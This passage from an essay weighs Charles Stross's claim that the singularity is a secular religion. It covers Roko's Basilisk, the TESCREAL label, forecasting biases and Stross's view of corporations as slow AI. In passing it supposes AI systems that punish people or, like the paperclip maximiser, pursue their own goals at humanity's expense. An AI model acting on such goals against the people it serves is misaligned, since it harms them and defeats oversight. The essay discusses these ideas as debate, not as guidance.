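4. Its sources go back through Tsiolkovsky to Fyodorov, a religious thinker.
5. If something looks like a religion, it probably is one.
6. So the singularity is no use as a model of the future.

The last step needs another premise, that religions are poor guides to the future. Stross more or less supplied it by adding that he was also a vehement atheist. But atheists generally reject a religion because they find the evidence for it inadequate. To reject the singularity on the same grounds, Stross would have to examine the evidence for it, which the comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

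Stross's example of hell was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist but didn't help to build it. He told his audience that anyone who hadn't heard of the Basilisk was now doomed, and compared the idea to the nastier parts of Presbyterian doctrine. The likeness is real, but few people who expect superhuman AI base their forecasts on the Basilisk, and the forum's founder deleted the post.

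Stross also compared the singularity to a design pattern, a standard solution that programmers reuse in many programs. This comparison weakens his argument. Good and bad programs can share a design pattern, so finding one tells you little about whether a program works.

The remark about miracles is by far the best part of the argument. It recalls a Sidney Harris cartoon in which a scientist has written "then a miracle occurs" in the middle of a blackboard proof, and a colleague suggests being more explicit at that step. Stross didn't say which steps he had in mind. One possibility is the jump from a machine as intelligent as a person to one that is vastly more intelligent. Chiang and Naam both examined that jump in detail and found gaps without comparing the singularity to Christianity. A gap in an engineering argument can also close later, as one did when developers worked out how to make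 software that could hold a conversation.

Stross then added two claims unrelated to religion. He saw little evidence that human-like AI with its own aims was coming soon, and he thought hardly anyone wanted it, since he expected it to spend all day on the sofa watching the Super Bowl. These claims repeat his 2011 argument and have the same strengths and weaknesses.

He said people were instead getting "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", which resemble our kind of intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. This is a strange thing to say while ruling out a singularity, because self-improving tools that nobody can understand are a large part of what Vinge was worried about, whether or not they resemble us. A 737 is unlike a seagull, but it flies much faster and carries well over a hundred people.

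At an event in Washington, Stross had separated the two ideas more carefully. According to *The rapture of the wonks* in The Space Review, he said that Vinge's concept "got contaminated" by Kurzweil and Moravec, and that for some people it had become a "secular religion" in which AI turns us into AIs and we all ascend to heaven. If the religious part is a later addition, objections to it don't refute Vinge's original concept.

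### What an origin can show

LessWrong readers discussed the Fyodorov post when it came out, in a thread started by jfm (2011), in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, who suspected that the post amounted to guilt by association. One reader asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. The same reader traced the Enlightenment through the Reformation to Martin Luther, who wrote viciously against Jews, and mockingly concluded that anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment must be antisemitic.

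A commenter at The New Atlantis gave a better example, pointing out that Russian religious ideas had also inspired some of the mathematics of infinity. In early twentieth-century Moscow, Dmitri Egorov and Nikolai Luzin did important work on infinite sets while sympathising with the Name Worshippers, an Orthodox movement that the church had condemned as heretical. This religious inspiration doesn't make their theorems any less true, because anyone can check the proofs.

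The objection applies with more force to Stross's 2017 talk, where he drew a conclusion, than to his 2011 post, which didn't say that transhumanism was false. One LessWrong reader complained that the post didn't assert anything, and thought Stross had written it mainly to start a conversation.

Still, the origin of a belief can matter. Another LessWrong reader thought that Fyodorov would be relevant if modern transhumanists had inherited some of his mistakes. An origin also matters to anyone who believes something mainly because other people do. Let $S$ be the claim that a singularity is coming and $B$ the fact that many clever people expect one. Then

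$$\frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(\text{not } S \mid B)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid \text{not } S)}.$$

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that clever people would expect a singularity if one were coming, and a 10 percent chance if it weren't. Their belief then multiplies the odds of a singularity by 6. But if the hope of escaping death raises the second figure to 50 percent, their belief multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Someone who had relied on their opinion should become much less confident. The odds don't fall below what the other evidence supports, though, so the hope of immortality isn't evidence against the singularity itself.

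Some people do seem to have come to the idea in the way Stross describes. The Guardian essay *God in the Machine* is by a writer who grew up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture. She later carried a book by Kurzweil everywhere in her backpack, like "a secret gospel", and afterwards found it strange that she hadn't been more sceptical. She is only one person, though, and she eventually noticed the resemblance to religion herself.

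Wishful thinking about death ought to show up in people's forecasts. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, suggested that people tend to predict a wonderful technology for about the latest date at which they could still expect to be alive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of dated forecasts of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), and didn't find it. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, which gives little confidence in the forecasters' methods but doesn't suggest that they chose dates they could just live to see. Forecasts that promise immortality might fit Kelly's pattern, and they need the most careful checking because their readers want them to be true.

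The LessWrong thread also contains a more formal version of the charge. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord argued that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who think faith doesn't need the support of reason. A reader replied that most believers think they need evidence and think they have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". I find this convincing because forecasters who give reasons and dates can lose the argument in public, as several have.

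### Former Christians and bad science fiction

In a 2025 interview with AFP, Stross made the charge against a wider group of beliefs. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who consider these beliefs influential in Silicon Valley, call them TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.) Stross said that this was what you get when bright former Christians with an interest in technology "reinvent religion", and compared it to religions that combine ideas from many sources.

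Two years earlier, in a speech quoted on the website Turn and Work, he had instead said that the same beliefs came straight out of an uncritical reading of bad old science fiction. Both accounts may be partly true, but whether the believers were once churchgoers matters less if they got their ideas from science fiction.

*There and Back Again*, an article in a religious studies journal, lists Stross's own novel *Accelerando* among those that encourage belief in the singularity and in immortality through uploading. Stross told AFP that he had taken inspiration from the extropians' mailing list, and that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" it too. So a novel based partly on believers' conversations made new believers, some of whom wrote to Stross to ask when the singularity would happen.

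Ozy Brennan answers the charge of a secular religion in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that the future will soon get very strange, but objects that critics often treat anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who slows it down will be responsible for deaths. Brennan adds that atheists have long looked for purpose in improving the world, and that this needn't be sinister. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate can depend on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years.

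### Vinge and the people who want to wait

Vinge fits the religious parallel badly. He named the singularity and feared it, listing human extinction among the possible results, and he promised nobody salvation. Near the end of his 1993 essay he considered immortality, but thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. By 2007, unlike most people who await the Second Coming, he was making plans for a world in which the event never came.

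The events of 2026 also fit the charge poorly. Several of the people who most expected rapid progress asked for it to slow down, and some delayed their own training runs. A believer awaiting the Rapture would have no reason to want it delayed. Sam Altman shows how hard it is to sort people into believers and nonbelievers. In a 2017 blog post that AFP quotes, he wrote that people would probably merge with machines "sooner than most people think", as one of Sterling's transhumanists might have. By November 2026 he was among those asking for limits.

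Fear of the singularity could also be called religious, since prophets have often warned of a doom that people might still avert. Sterling's list includes the frightened too. But if both hope and fear count as religious, as belief in the Rapture or the apocalypse, then so will almost anyone who thinks the singularity is important. We would then learn very little about any particular person from the comparison, and nothing about whether that person is right.

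### Corporations as slow AI

After dismissing the singularity, Stross argued that we have already lived for centuries with "very old, very slow AIs" in the form of corporations. In the published text of the talk, he describes them as artificial persons that have their own goals and replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells.

Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use up the solar system to do it. Whatever a company sells, it has to make money, or it will go bankrupt or be bought by a rival. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. About one and a quarter million people die in road accidents every year as a side effect of selling cars. Governments appoint regulators to restrain such companies, but the regulators often come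 from the industry, and the rules tend to come late. The EU, for instance, didn't require websites to warn people about cookies until 2011, when companies already had other ways to track them.

Cory Doctorow wrote on Boing Boing that he and Ted Chiang shared this view. He thought technology executives who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the companies they nominally run. Perhaps they are, but this is another argument from origin. Elon Musk's fear of AI could be justified even if it came entirely from running Tesla.

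The comparison usefully draws attention to harm that companies already do and to the pressure on AI companies to make money, but it has no bearing on whether software can improve itself. Naam did use corporations to address that question, as examples of superhuman designers that haven't improved themselves at a runaway pace. Stross also said that the law, which copes badly with slow AIs, would cope even worse with "true AIs" that evolve too fast for it.

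Stross's idea of corporations as slow AI also weakens his first argument, that nobody will build a machine with motives of its own. By his account, a corporation pursues goals its customers never asked for, without being conscious or wanting to rest. If an organisation made of people can do this, it is hard to see why a program couldn't.
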